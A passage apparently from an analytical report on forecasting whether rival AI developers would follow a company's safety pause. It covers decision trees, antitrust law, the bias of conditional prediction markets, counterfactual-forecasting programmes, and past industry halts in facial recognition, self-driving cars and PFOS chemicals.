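If the company that pauses is clearly ahead, rivals that continue have a chance to catch up and to win customers and investors. If the companies are level, a rival that also pauses keeps its position. This suggests that rivals are less likely to pause when a clear leader does.

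It is also reasonable to argue that rivals are more likely to follow a pause by the leader. The leader's models may be the first to show a problem that everyone else will meet in a few months, so its evidence may be worth more. A pause by a distant third-place company may not persuade anyone. The tree assumes that the temptation to catch up is slightly stronger, but experts would be most likely to disagree about the direction of the effect on this branch.

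Chinese competitors seem unlikely to stop, which makes following a pause less attractive in both cases. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China called the American appeal for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic". A forecast for a Chinese developer would need its own tree, with much lower probabilities of following.

#### What the rival finds in its own models

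A rival that looks for the same fault and finds it has its own evidence, and its staff know about it. If it carries on and something goes wrong, regulators and courts may later read its internal reports. A rival that looks and finds nothing, by contrast, can honestly say that it checked.

Finding a fault still doesn't guarantee a pause. The company may be able to repair it while training continues, or may have repaired it months earlier. It may also prefer not to look hard for faults, in which case the forecaster learns less from its silence.

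### Separate decisions and agreements

Calling a rival's chief executive and agreeing to stop together would make the rival more likely to follow, but it could also turn a low-risk decision to pause into a high-risk one under US antitrust law.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a case under it requires an agreement. A company that decides on its own to pause has not made one, and neither, generally, has a rival that reads the announcement and separately decides to follow. Courts normally want evidence of an agreement beyond the fact that two competitors acted alike, but private talks just before matching announcements might provide some.

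An agreement to pause is riskier because it looks like a pact between competitors to limit output. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs benefits against harms, but they usually treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Felstead doubts that safety would be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more sympathetic to a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

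Felstead also considers a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, a developer pauses if its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor that can order pauses, the risk is higher, because one company's failed test still restricts another company's output. A formal agreement among the companies is the riskiest option. The features that make a pause credible to rivals, such as firm commitments and penalties for breaking them, are also good evidence that an agreement exists.

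Congress could largely remove the problem by requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that stop to obey a law are not conspiring. Until then, a company's safest way to influence a rival is probably to publish its reasons and let the rival decide. Public information about the first two branches is therefore especially important.

### Working the tree

The numbers below are illustrative. They don't come from a panel or from past cases.

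Suppose there is a 60% chance that the reason for the pause could also apply to the rival. If it could, the rival has a 40% chance of finding a similar fault in its own models within the 60 days. If the reason is particular to the first company, that chance is 10%. If the rival finds a similar fault, it has a 50% chance of pausing in either case. If it finds nothing, its chance of pausing is 15% when the reason could apply to it and 5% when it couldn't.

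There are four routes to an answer:

- The reason could apply and the rival finds a fault: 0.6 × 0.4 × 50% = 12%
- The reason could apply and the rival finds nothing: 0.6 × 0.6 × 15% = 5.4%
- The reason is particular to the first company, but the rival finds a fault: 0.4 × 0.1 × 50% = 2%
- The reason is particular to the first company and the rival finds nothing: 0.4 × 0.9 × 5% = 1.8%

The total is 21.2%.

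The other two branches adjust these figures. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the pause is short and checkable, which multiplies the rival's chance of following by 1.3; otherwise, the multiplier is 0.8. Suppose also that the first company is equally likely to have a clear lead or not, with multipliers of 0.8 and 1.2 respectively. If these two branches are independent of each other and of the first two, each pair of multipliers averages to 1 when weighted by probability, so the overall probability stays at about 21%. The probability for individual combinations ranges from 3% to 78%.

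The last column of the table gives each branch's VOI as a percentage of the maximum, calculated with the formula from the extinction study.

| Branch | Favourable answer and its chance | Chance of a follow-on pause if so | Chance if not | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's own models | It finds a similar fault (28%) | 50% | 10% | 17% |
| Reason for the pause | It could apply to the rival (60%) | 29% | 9.5% | 6% |
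| Length and verifiability | Short and checkable (40%) | 28% | 17% | 1.5% |
| First company's lead | No clear lead (50%) | 25% | 17% | 1% |

What the rival finds in its own models matters most by far. The reason for the pause comes second, largely because it affects how likely the rival is to find anything. About two-thirds of the 21% comes from cases where the rival finds a fault in its own models, and it might have paused in some of those cases even if the first company had kept training.

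This ranking depends on the assumption that half of the companies that find a fault will pause. If most repair it without stopping, and only 25% pause, the overall probability falls to 14%. The rival's findings would then remove 4.2% of the uncertainty and the reason for the pause 3.8%, which is nearly equal. A panel with time for only one question should probably ask what a company does after finding a fault.

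The most informative branch for a forecaster may not be the most useful one for a company considering a pause, because the company can't choose what is wrong with its rival's models. It can make its own pause short and checkable, which on these numbers would raise the rival's chance of following from 21% to about 28%. It could also publish enough detail for rivals to test for the same fault. If that raised the chance of a rival finding a shared fault from 40% to 70%, the rival's chance of following would be 27.5%. With both measures, it would be about 36%. Either measure could change the decision of a company that needs at least a 25% chance of being followed.

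## Conditional markets and the difference between prediction and cause

A company deciding whether to pause needs to know what its pause would cause its rivals to do. A conditional forecast estimates what rivals do in the cases where the company pauses, and in many of those cases something else has already given everyone a reason to stop. Even an accurate forecast can therefore be the wrong number for the decision. Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem since at least 1999, mostly in connection with conditional markets, in which people bet on one event on the condition that another happens.

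### How a conditional market works

Suppose a site sells a contract that pays $1 if Google pauses within 60 days of a pause by OpenAI, and a trader buys it for 30 cents. If OpenAI pauses and Google doesn't follow within 60 days, the trader gets nothing. If OpenAI doesn't pause before the deadline, the site cancels the trade and refunds the 30 cents.

The refund is what makes the price a conditional probability. A trader who buys at price x has an expected profit of

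P(T) × (P(F|T) − x)

which is zero only when x equals P(F|T). A less likely trigger shrinks the possible profit but doesn't change the fair price.

A wrong price is less likely to get corrected when the trigger is unlikely. Suppose the right price is 30 cents, the market price is 20 cents, and the trigger has a 6% chance of happening. A trader who spots the mistake expects to make 0.6 cents on every 20 cents invested, or 3%. If the site holds the money for a year, a savings account might pay as much. A site can reduce this problem by letting traders use the same money in many conditional markets at once, since most of them will end in refunds.

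### The 1996 presidential race

The Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange that the University of Iowa runs for research, offered conditional contracts on the 1996 US presidential election. One market covered who would win the Republican nomination. Other markets, running at the same time, covered the share of the vote each party would get if a particular Republican became the nominee. *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems* (Berg and Rietz, 2003) argues that Republicans could have inferred from the prices that Bob Dole was a weak candidate whose nomination would lead to a victory for Bill Clinton.

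Republicans nominated Dole, and Clinton won. The forecast of who would win if Dole were nominated was correct, but nobody can check the forecasts for the other possible nominees.

The prices also may not have shown that Dole was weak. A strong economy, for example, would have helped Clinton against any Republican. It might also have discouraged ambitious newcomers from running and left the nomination to a party veteran like Dole. The Republican vote would then have been low when Dole was the nominee, even if he was as good a candidate as anyone else. A party choosing a nominee needs to separate the candidate's own effect on the vote from the effects of conditions like the economy, but the price combines them.

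### Why the forecast can be 52% when the answer is 15%

The same error can occur with a pause, and it can be large. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious security incident in some period. The company has a 50% chance of pausing if there is an incident and a 1% chance if there isn't. Its rivals also pause 60% of the time when it pauses after an incident, but only 10% of the time when it pauses without one.

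The table shows what would happen on average over 1,000 such periods. The last row is for a company that pauses every time, whether or not there has been an incident.

| | Serious incident | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Company pauses | 50 | 9 | 59 |
| Company pauses and rivals also pause | 30 | 0.9 | 30.9 |
| Rivals would pause if the company paused every time | 60 | 90 | 150 |

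The correct conditional forecast is 30.9/59, or about 52%. But if the company decided to pause regardless of incidents, rivals would match only 150 of 1,000 pauses, or 15%. Rivals behave the same way in both calculations. The answers differ because about 85% of actual pauses follow an incident, while only 10% of all periods contain one.

Statisticians write the second figure as P(F|do(T)), where "do" means that someone makes T happen instead of waiting to see whether it does. In this example,

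P(F|T) = 0.85 × 60% + 0.15 × 10% ≈ 52%

P(F|do(T)) = 0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 10% = 15%

Some rivals would have paused anyway, so the company's pause doesn't account for all of the 15%. Suppose that if the company carries on, its rivals pause 40% of the time after an incident and 4% of the time without one. Over all periods they would pause 7.6% of the time, so the company's pause raises their chance of pausing from 7.6% to 15%, or 7.4 percentage points. In a Metaculus conditional pair, the "if yes" forecast would be 52% and the "if no" forecast about 6%, a gap more than six times the true effect.

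Scoring doesn't correct this. If forecasters answered this conditional question many times, the 52% forecast would have an average Brier score of about 0.25 and the 15% forecast about 0.39. The forecaster who said 15% would score much worse despite having correctly estimated the result of a deliberate pause, because the question is about something else.

A company usually knows whether it has just had an incident, so it should expect rivals to match a pause 60% of the time if it has and 10% if it hasn't, rather than use either average (52% or 15%). A company that needs at least a 25% chance of being followed would then pause only after an incident, whereas relying on the 52% forecast would lead it to pause in both cases. The 15% average is useful mainly to a company committing in advance, for instance by promising to stop for two weeks next March whatever happens.

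The company may also need both the total and the increase. After an incident, it would use the 60% total to estimate how much ground it would lose by pausing, because that depends on whether its rivals stop for any reason. It would use the 20-point increase to estimate how much its own pause would change the industry.

### Dynomight's criticism and Hanson's reply

In his 1999 article "Decision Markets", the economist Robin Hanson proposed using conditional markets to guide decisions. Applied to government, the idea became known as futarchy. In one version, legislators define a measure of national welfare, and a bill can't become law if traders clearly expect welfare to be lower with the bill than without it.

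This only works if the prices reflect what the bill would cause. An early criticism, *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015), used an imaginary election to show how a society that followed such prices could make the wrong choice. The blogger Dynomight made a similar point in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), comparing conditional markets to observational studies. Such a study might find that people who take a vitamin live longer, but only because healthier people are more likely to take it.

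Dynomight (2025) argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that even if conditional markets gave perfect conditional probabilities, these would be the wrong thing to measure. If P(A|B) is 0.9, someone who observes B should expect A 90% of the time, but the chance of A if somebody chooses to do B can differ.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson recounts how Bolton Bailey turned one of Dynomight's thought experiments into a real market. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Each coin has its own market. Twenty-four hours before trading closes, the organiser reveals which kind of coin B is. The organiser then flips the coin with the higher price and cancels the other market.

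Traders knew that coin A was slightly more likely to land heads, but they bid coin B's price far above coin A's. They were right to do so. If coin B turns out to be the tails kind, its price collapses, the organiser flips coin A, and everyone who bought coin B gets a refund. The buyers of coin B lose money only if the organiser flips it despite the bad news. If the wrong coin gets flipped with probability α, the fair early price of coin B is

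0.59(1 − α) / (0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α)

With a 5% chance of such a mistake, that is 96 cents for a coin with a 59% chance of heads.

Bailey's prices became accurate once the organiser revealed the coin. Dynomight then described a version in which they might not. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals coin B. Traders never know which will come first, so even in the last minute before the decision, coin B's fair price is about 74 cents, not 59.

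Hanson agrees that both prices are badly biased, and argues that the bias arises when traders set a price, new information then comes out, and someone makes a decision that depends on that information. Hanson calls this decision selection bias and says it has been part of the discussion since 1999. To avoid it, Hanson recommends letting people with access to the decision maker's information trade, and having the decision maker announce the timing just before deciding. If the timing is uncertain, as in Dynomight's second game, a new market can open before every possible decision, with waiting as one of the options.

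The two disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that a price set long before a decision can mislead, and the remaining question is how often a decision maker can avoid this. Pauses look like a hard case. If a site had opened a conditional market on an OpenAI pause in June 2026, traders would have set a price before the Hugging Face incident became public, and OpenAI would then have paused because of the incident.

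### Can traders profit from leaving a forecast wrong?

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified a separate problem that arises because the decision determines which bets count. Suppose a company promises to pause if the market price implies at least a 25% chance that a rival will follow. The price is 30 cents, but one trader has good reason to think the true chance is 10%.

In an ordinary market, this trader would sell until the price reached 10 cents. Here, pushing the price below 25 cents would stop the company from pausing, and the site would cancel every trade. The trader therefore makes more by selling only until the price reaches 25 or 26 cents. The company then pauses based on a forecast that the market's best-informed trader knew was too high but had no reason to correct. The rival probably doesn't follow, and the trader profits.

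Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can fully solve this problem in a market where the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast. The problem would remain even without common causes. It is probably minor for today's public questions about pauses, because no AI company has promised to act on them, but it would get worse if a company started to rely on a market.

### Choosing at random

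*Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) showed that traders profit from forecasting honestly if the decision maker gives every option at least a small chance and adjusts the payouts to match. Suppose the company follows the market's advice 95% of the time and does the opposite 5% of the time. The market multiplies winnings and losses on the recommended option by 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and those on the other option by 1/0.05, or 20. On average, each forecast counts equally, whichever option the market favours. The trader in the last example can push the price down to 10 cents, because the profit is 20 times as large in the rare case where the company pauses anyway.

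Chen's method pays people according to a scoring formula. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to implement the same method with contracts that people buy and sell. Traders' expected payoff is the same under both, though their actual winnings may be distributed differently.

A lottery also solves the problem of the common cause, because pauses chosen by lot are no more likely after an incident than at any other time. In the earlier example, a contract that counted only those pauses would be worth 15 cents.

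With a safety pause, though, a company that went against the market's advice one time in 20 would sometimes keep training a model it had good reason to stop, and no responsible board should agree to that. The company could instead draw lots over something less important, such as whether a routine training run starts two weeks late. To limit the harm further, it could open markets on many decisions, pick one at random, and decide only that one by lot.

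But rivals respond partly to what they infer from a pause. In the example, some of the 10% who match a pause without an incident presumably suspect that the company knows something. If they learned that it had decided by lottery, they would have no reason to suspect this, and the figure might fall to the 4% who would have paused anyway. The company can't easily hide the lottery, because it has to describe the process in the market's rules, which rivals can read.

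A better use of randomization would be to vary the details of a genuine pause. A company that needs to stop for at least two weeks could choose randomly between two weeks and four. Rivals would still be responding to a real safety concern, and the company would get an unbiased forecast of whether the extra two weeks make them more likely to follow. It wouldn't learn whether pausing at all has any effect.

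### Putting the reason in the question

A much easier remedy is to ask a separate question for each reason for pausing, as in a conditional tree. Forecasters might estimate the chance that Google will pause if OpenAI pauses after a serious incident, and separately the chance that Google will pause if OpenAI pauses without an incident. In the example, the forecasts would be 60% and 10%, and the company could use whichever matched its situation.

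How well this works depends on how precisely the question describes the reason. Suppose half of all serious incidents are mild and half are severe. The company pauses after 20% of the mild ones, and rivals match 40% of those pauses. It pauses after 80% of the severe ones, and rivals match 80% of those. Most pauses after an incident would then follow a severe one, and the correct forecast that rivals would match such a pause would be 72%. If the company paused after every incident, rivals would match only 60% of its pauses. The error of 12 points is much smaller than the original 37, but a company that relied on the 72% forecast after a mild incident would still be far too optimistic, because the true figure would be 40%. Some common causes, such as a change in the political mood, are also hard to write into a question.

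Splitting the question into pauses with and without an incident leaves less evidence for each. Only nine of the 59 pauses in the table happen without an incident, and these are the most informative about whether rivals follow an example. A forecasting site would have to run more than 100 questions about such pauses, on average, for one to be triggered.

Someone also has to decide why the company paused. The company's own explanation is the obvious evidence, but the company may describe a forced repair as voluntary. The criteria could require both a stated reason and no reported incident at the company in, say, the previous 60 days. The question could still resolve wrongly if an incident came to light later.

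### Forecasting just before the decision

Hanson's preferred remedy is to shorten the time between the forecast and the decision. If a company announces on Monday that it will decide on Friday whether to pause, traders can take into account any public incident that has already happened, so they no longer have to guess what kind of news might lead to one.

Traders may still have to guess what the company knows. Suppose there is no public sign of an incident, but traders think there is a 3% chance of a hidden one. If the company pauses at the same rates as before, about 61% of its pauses would follow a hidden incident. If rivals also respond as before once they learn the reason, the right price is about 40 cents. A company that knows there has been no incident should expect only a 10% chance of being matched, so the price is four times too high for its purposes.

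This is why Hanson wants insiders to trade. If a public market bans a company's employees from trading, as Kalshi does, it is unlikely to give the company a forecast that reflects what the company knows.

If a company announced a decision date, rivals would learn that it was considering a pause and could respond before it had decided. Some decisions also can't wait for a scheduled date. OpenAI had to stop a run immediately when its agent reached the live internet in September 2026, though a planned delay like Anthropic's in November leaves more time. Hanson suggests daily markets for cases where the timing is uncertain, but these would probably attract too few traders, given how little money people have put into existing contracts on pauses.

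A company can get most of the benefit without a market. It could brief a few outside forecasters under a confidentiality agreement, tell them everything relevant about its reasons, and, shortly before it decides, ask them for the probability that each rival pauses if the company pauses and the probability if it doesn't. The forecasters would know about any incident, so they would learn little from the company's choice that they hadn't already considered. Nobody could score both answers, but the difference between them would be an estimate of how much the company's pause changes each rival's chance of pausing. This seems the most practical of the remedies for a decision that a company has to make once and in private.

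### Scoring forecasts of what would have happened

In the real world, nobody can see what rivals would have done if a company had made the other choice. IARPA tried to address this problem with a programme called Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS). A counterfactual forecast is a statement about what would have happened in different circumstances. An example is "If OpenAI hadn't disclosed its July incident, Anthropic wouldn't have paused in August." The historical record alone can't show whether this is true.

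IARPA wrote in its *Proposers Day Notification for Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* (2017) that organisations base their lessons from past failures on counterfactual statements, yet hardly anyone had measured how often those statements were accurate. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA* gave July 2018 as the programme's planned start.

FOCUS used simulated worlds because researchers can rerun them with one thing changed. Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes two, a pandemic simulator and the strategy game Civilization V. The researchers knew what would have happened in the simulated pandemic under a different policy, so they could mark forecasters' answers right or wrong. Another round used a form of chess in which players see only part of the board.

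Several teams competed. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, who had led the Good Judgment Project in IARPA's earlier tournament, entered with some of their superforecasters, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. Charles River Analytics worked with three universities and a research institute on a $4.5 million project to help analysts consider several paths that events could have taken, according to its article *The “What If” Continuum*. A team that included Raytheon BBN studied how to combine the forecasts of small groups and presented the work in a conference poster, *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021).

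IARPA says that hundreds of people made predictions in these simulations and that the programme improved analysts' ability to learn from the past. Its summary gives no accuracy figures, and the programme as a whole doesn't seem to have a published score. FOCUS is therefore good evidence that counterfactual forecasts can be scored, but not that people make them well.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) reports results for language models using Freeciv, a free strategy game in the style of Civilization. Forecasters read a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and predict what will happen 30 to 210 turns later. To test causal forecasts, the researchers copied the saved game, changed one thing, and let the new version play on. In one test they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury. This creates a real outcome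 for P(F|do(T)), because the researchers made the change themselves and nothing in the game could have prompted it.

All nine models in the comparison had a positive average gain on both tests, ranging from 0.013 to 0.062. The researchers also checked whether the models were just reacting to a question that began with "if". Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score hardly moved when they added a condition that changed nothing, going from 0.169 to 0.165, but it was 0.360 with the real change of government. This suggests the model was responding to the change itself, though its response could still be a poor prediction.

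Even ordinary forecasts in the game were difficult. The nine models' average Brier scores on yes-or-no questions ranged from 0.220 to 0.313, while always answering 50% would score 0.25. All of these models are now fairly old. A pilot with ten people used questions with numerical answers, and their combined forecasts were close to a baseline that treated every range of answers as equally likely.

Lee and colleagues describe the causal tests as demonstrations, and warn that skill at the game may not transfer to worlds with adaptive, human-like opponents. This is a serious limitation for forecasting pauses, because Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, whereas a rival AI company will try to work out why the first company paused and whether it means to resume. Researchers could build a closer match by having language models play the executives of competing companies, and then run each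 game twice, with and without a pause. Forecasters could practise on such games and be scored on both branches, but the scores would measure how well they predict simulated executives.

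## Company halts in facial recognition, self-driving cars and PFOS chemicals

Companies in other industries have also stopped selling, testing or making something over safety or ethical concerns while their rivals were free to continue. Researchers can't rerun these halts as they can a game of Freeciv, but real executives had money at stake, and enough years have passed to find out what most of the rivals did.

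In June 2020 IBM gave up facial recognition. In March 2018 Uber suspended its tests of self-driving cars, and in May 2000 3M announced that it would stop making a group of chemicals used in stain repellents. Each time, a forecaster could have estimated the chance that a rival would stop comparable work within 60 days, or within three years. The longer period allows for factories and laws, which change more slowly than AI training plans.

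Nobody seems to have put these questions to forecasters at the time. Anyone writing them now knows what happened and can easily pick a wording that makes the rivals look more or less cooperative than they were, so the table for each halt includes several reasonable wordings.

### Facial recognition, June 2020

On 8 June 2020, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. He also opposed using such technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). IBM would also stop researching and developing the technology, according to Digital Trends' *IBM will no longer develop or research facial recognition tech*. The company gave no date for resuming this work.

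Two weeks earlier, a Minneapolis police officer had killed George Floyd, and protests had spread across the country. Krishna wrote in support of the Justice in Policing Act, a police reform bill then before Congress.

Fortune (2020) called IBM's exit the boldest move yet by a big technology company against discriminatory uses of facial recognition. But IBM may not have given up much, because a company with a reputation for biased software has less to lose by leaving than a market leader does. Consumer Reports described research in which IBM's software had an error rate of almost 35% for darker-skinned women and less than 1% for lighter-skinned men.

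IBM's rivals had quite different businesses. Amazon and Microsoft sold facial recognition as one of many cloud computing services. Clearview AI, Idemia and NEC supplied police forces with systems designed to identify people. Google had said in 2018 that it would not sell general-purpose facial recognition until it had worked through the policy questions, so it had no such sales to halt.

Amazon responded within two days, announcing on Wednesday 10 June a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition service. It went on supplying organisations that look for missing children and trafficking victims, and it hoped that Congress would use the year to pass suitable rules. Congress did not do so. On 18 May 2021, about three weeks before the year was up, Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely, according to ACLU of Washington (2021), the state branch of a civil liberties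 group. The company doesn't appear to have lifted it in the following two years.

Amazon's moratorium is a partial slowdown compared with IBM's exit from the whole general-purpose facial recognition market, but it is a matching pause if only sales to police count as comparable work.

On 11 June Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company did not sell facial recognition to American police departments and had no plans to do so until there was a national law, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft had no such sales to give up, so its promise not to start counts as a statement of support rather than a third company's withdrawal. Clearview AI, Idemia and NEC kept selling to police, which counts as no change.

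#### Did Amazon follow IBM?

Amazon acted very soon after IBM, but it had plenty of other reasons to act and may not have been responding to IBM. Pisani (2020), in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*, noted that Amazon did not say why it was acting then. The ACLU had revealed Amazon's sales to police two years earlier and had campaigned against them since (ACLU, 2020). Shareholders had voted on several proposals about Rekognition and other surveillance products at Amazon's annual meeting on 27 May, two days after Floyd's death, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*. Vanian (2020), in *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*, described the decision in the context of the nationwide protests. Amazon itself mentioned that Congress seemed ready to regulate.

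The protests and the bill would have happened even if IBM had kept quiet, and the protests are a clear common cause of both IBM's and Amazon's decisions. IBM's letter probably did affect the timing, because once one large company had withdrawn, campaigners and reporters could ask the others whether they would do the same. But it seems much less likely that the letter would have led Amazon to halt in, say, June 2019, when there were no protests and no bill.

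The moratorium may also have required little sacrifice from Amazon. Thorbecke (2020), in *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*, reported that some campaigners dismissed it as a "public relations stunt". That seems too harsh, since Amazon later made the restriction indefinite, but the campaigners couldn't have known in June 2020 that it would.

#### The question on 8 June 2020

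A forecasting site could have posted the question, "Will another company that supplies facial recognition to US police stop doing so, for at least 30 days, by the deadline?" The deadline would have been 7 August 2020 for the 60-day period and 8 June 2023 for the three-year period.

| Version of the question | Within 60 days | Within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Any other supplier stops supplying US police | Yes, Amazon | Yes |
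| Microsoft stops supplying US police | No; it said it wasn't supplying them | No |
| Clearview AI stops supplying US police | No | No |
| Amazon or Microsoft leaves the general-purpose market, as IBM did | No | No |
| Amazon's moratorium is in force on the last day | Yes | Probably yes |

The answer here depends far more on who counts as a rival than on the time allowed. A forecaster who said 30% on the day would have a Brier score of 0.49 on the first version and 0.09 on the version about Clearview AI. The first version resolves Yes even though a police department could still buy facial recognition from several other companies. The Clearview AI version is more useful to a company worried about losing business to less scrupulous competitors.

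Time matters only in the last row. On 8 June, nobody outside Amazon knew that a moratorium was coming. Once Amazon announced a one-year moratorium, the 60-day answer was close to certain. The three-year answer was less certain because Amazon had tied the moratorium to the hope that a law would pass, and could have ended it in June 2021 without breaking any promise.

The word "police" would have needed a definition too. Amazon's announcement did not specify whether it covered federal agencies, so people who agreed on what Amazon had announced could still have disputed the answer to a question about "law enforcement".

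### Self-driving cars, March 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human safety driver at the wheel. Uber then suspended its self-driving tests throughout North America.

Fortune (2018) reported the day after the crash that Uber had halted its cars before, when a human driver hit and overturned one, and had resumed operations two days later. A forecast of another short halt, based on that precedent, would have been wrong. The halt in Arizona stopped being Uber's decision alone on 26 March, when the state's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended the company's permission to test on public roads after seeing a police video of the crash that he found "disturbing and alarming", according to DW's *Arizona halts Uber self-driving car tests* (2018).

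Uber also chose not to renew its California permit, which was due to expire on 31 March, according to KQED. On 23 May it closed its Arizona programme and dismissed 300 test drivers (Pullen, 2018, *Uber’s Autonomous Driving Program to Shut Down in Arizona Following Fatal Crash*). Uber returned to public roads on a small scale in Pittsburgh in December 2018 and agreed to sell the self-driving unit two years later.

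Several other companies were testing near Phoenix at the time of the crash. Fortune named Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, the chipmaker Intel, and Cruise, a start-up owned by General Motors (GM). Waymo and Cruise were probably Uber's closest competitors, since both wanted to carry paying passengers in driverless cars. Toyota, Nvidia, BMW, Nissan and Hyundai also had self-driving projects.

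#### Who stopped

Toyota was the first to pause. By 20 March it had suspended public-road tests of its self-driving "Chauffeur" system, according to *Toyota Will “Pause” Testing of Autonomous Vehicles On Public Roads* (Eisenstein, 2018). The pause covered Japan, California and Michigan. Toyota kept testing semi-autonomous cars on closed circuits.

On 27 March, Nvidia also suspended its self-driving tests on public roads worldwide, according to Computerworld, while people continued to drive its data-collection cars. Both suspensions count as matching pauses because Toyota and Nvidia stopped the same activity that Uber had stopped, even though neither stopped developing self-driving cars.

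BMW expressed sympathy but said the accident would not affect its project, according to *Toyota suspends self-driving car tests after Uber death* (2018), an Agence France-Presse report. Nissan made no comment. Eisenstein described Hyundai as adding "caution" to its programme, which might be a partial slowdown or only a statement.

Waymo and GM kept testing. Within days of the crash, Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said he was confident that Waymo's technology could have handled the situation, and by the end of the year Waymo was charging passengers for rides in the Phoenix suburbs. The paid service looks like part of an existing plan, though Waymo may also have sped up.

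#### Were they responding to the crash or to Uber?

Toyota and Nvidia both explained their decisions by citing the crash, and neither gave Uber's suspension as a reason. Toyota wanted its drivers to have time to "emotionally process this tragedy", according to a statement quoted in *Toyota suspends self-driving car tests after Uber death*. The Japan Times (2018) reported that Toyota would not speculate about the cause of the crash or what it meant for the industry. Nvidia wanted to learn from the crash. If Uber had kept its cars on the road, both companies would still have had these reasons, and perhaps a stronger wish to distance themselves from Uber.

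Nvidia had a further reason to suspend testing because it supplied Uber. Its shares fell 7.8% on the day, cutting its market value by more than $11 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia halts self-driving tests in wake of Uber accident* (2018). TechRadar reported that Nvidia was also launching a system for testing self-driving software in simulation, which made the timing of the suspension convenient. The suspension may still have been sincere, but this suggests that Nvidia had less to lose by stopping than Waymo did.

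Early evidence about the cause may have made it easier for rivals to carry on. Eisenstein reported that the Tempe police initially thought Uber's car was not at fault. A rival that accepted this had no particular defect to look for in its own cars. Krafcik's remarks suggest that a rival could also decide to carry on because it blamed Uber's technology.

#### The question on 19 March 2018

For self-driving cars, the question could have been, "Will another developer suspend tests of self-driving cars on public roads, and give safety as a reason, by the deadline?" Counting from 19 March 2018, the 60-day deadline was 18 May 2018 and the three-year deadline was 19 March 2021.

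| Version of the question | Within 60 days | Within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Any other developer suspends road tests | Yes, Nvidia, and arguably Toyota | Yes |
| Toyota suspends road tests for at least 30 days | Unclear | Unclear |
| Waymo or GM suspends road tests | No | Yes, if a pandemic counts as a safety reason |
| BMW suspends road tests because of the crash | No | No known suspension |

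Toyota's halt is an arguable case because the company gave its drivers' distress as the reason. Most people would probably accept that as a safety reason, since a distracted safety driver is dangerous, but Toyota did not describe it that way. A strict judge could refuse to count Toyota, and for the week before Nvidia's announcement, the answer to the question would have depended on that ruling.

Waymo and GM both suspended road tests within three years of Uber's crash, but they did so in March 2020 because of the coronavirus, partly to protect their staff. If a forecaster had confidently predicted that Waymo would never stop in response to the crash, the forecast would have been good, but on a loosely worded question it would have been scored as wrong two years later. A question with a long deadline needs to require the rival to mention the original event or exclude unrelated causes by name,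 though its author may not think to list a pandemic.

A minimum length raises a different problem, because the end of a halt that follows a death is usually harder to date than the start. Toyota promised only to resume "at an appropriate time", and Nvidia described its suspension as temporary. A company that suspends tests after a death has good reason to tell the press, but much less reason to announce that testing has resumed.

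This result depends on who counts as a rival as much as the facial recognition result did. Toyota and Nvidia suspended their tests, but neither was competing directly with Uber to run a driverless taxi service. If the list had included only companies trying to launch such a service soon, the 60-day answer would probably have been No. A forecast for "any developer" would have been little help to Uber in judging whether it was about to lose ground to Waymo.

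### PFOS, May 2000

PFOS, short for perfluorooctane sulfonate, belongs to a large family of synthetic chemicals called PFAS. It repels oil and water and hardly breaks down in the environment. Manufacturers used PFOS and related compounds in firefighting foam and to protect carpets, clothes and food packaging.

On 16 May 2000, 3M, by far the largest producer, announced that it would phase out the chemistry behind these products, including many sold under its Scotchgard brand. According to 3M (2000), the products made up about 2% of its nearly $16 billion in annual sales, and about 1,500 of its 71,000 employees had jobs connected with them. The company expected a one-off charge of about $200 million. It maintained that the products were safe, but reported that new tests could detect the compound at extremely low levels in people and throughout the environment. It said the decision was based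 on its "principles of responsible environmental management".

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), however, said that 3M's decision to phase out the chemicals followed negotiations with the agency, and that the chemicals could pose a long-term risk to human health, according to EHS Today's *3M To Phase Out Chemicals Used in Scotchgard Line* (2000).

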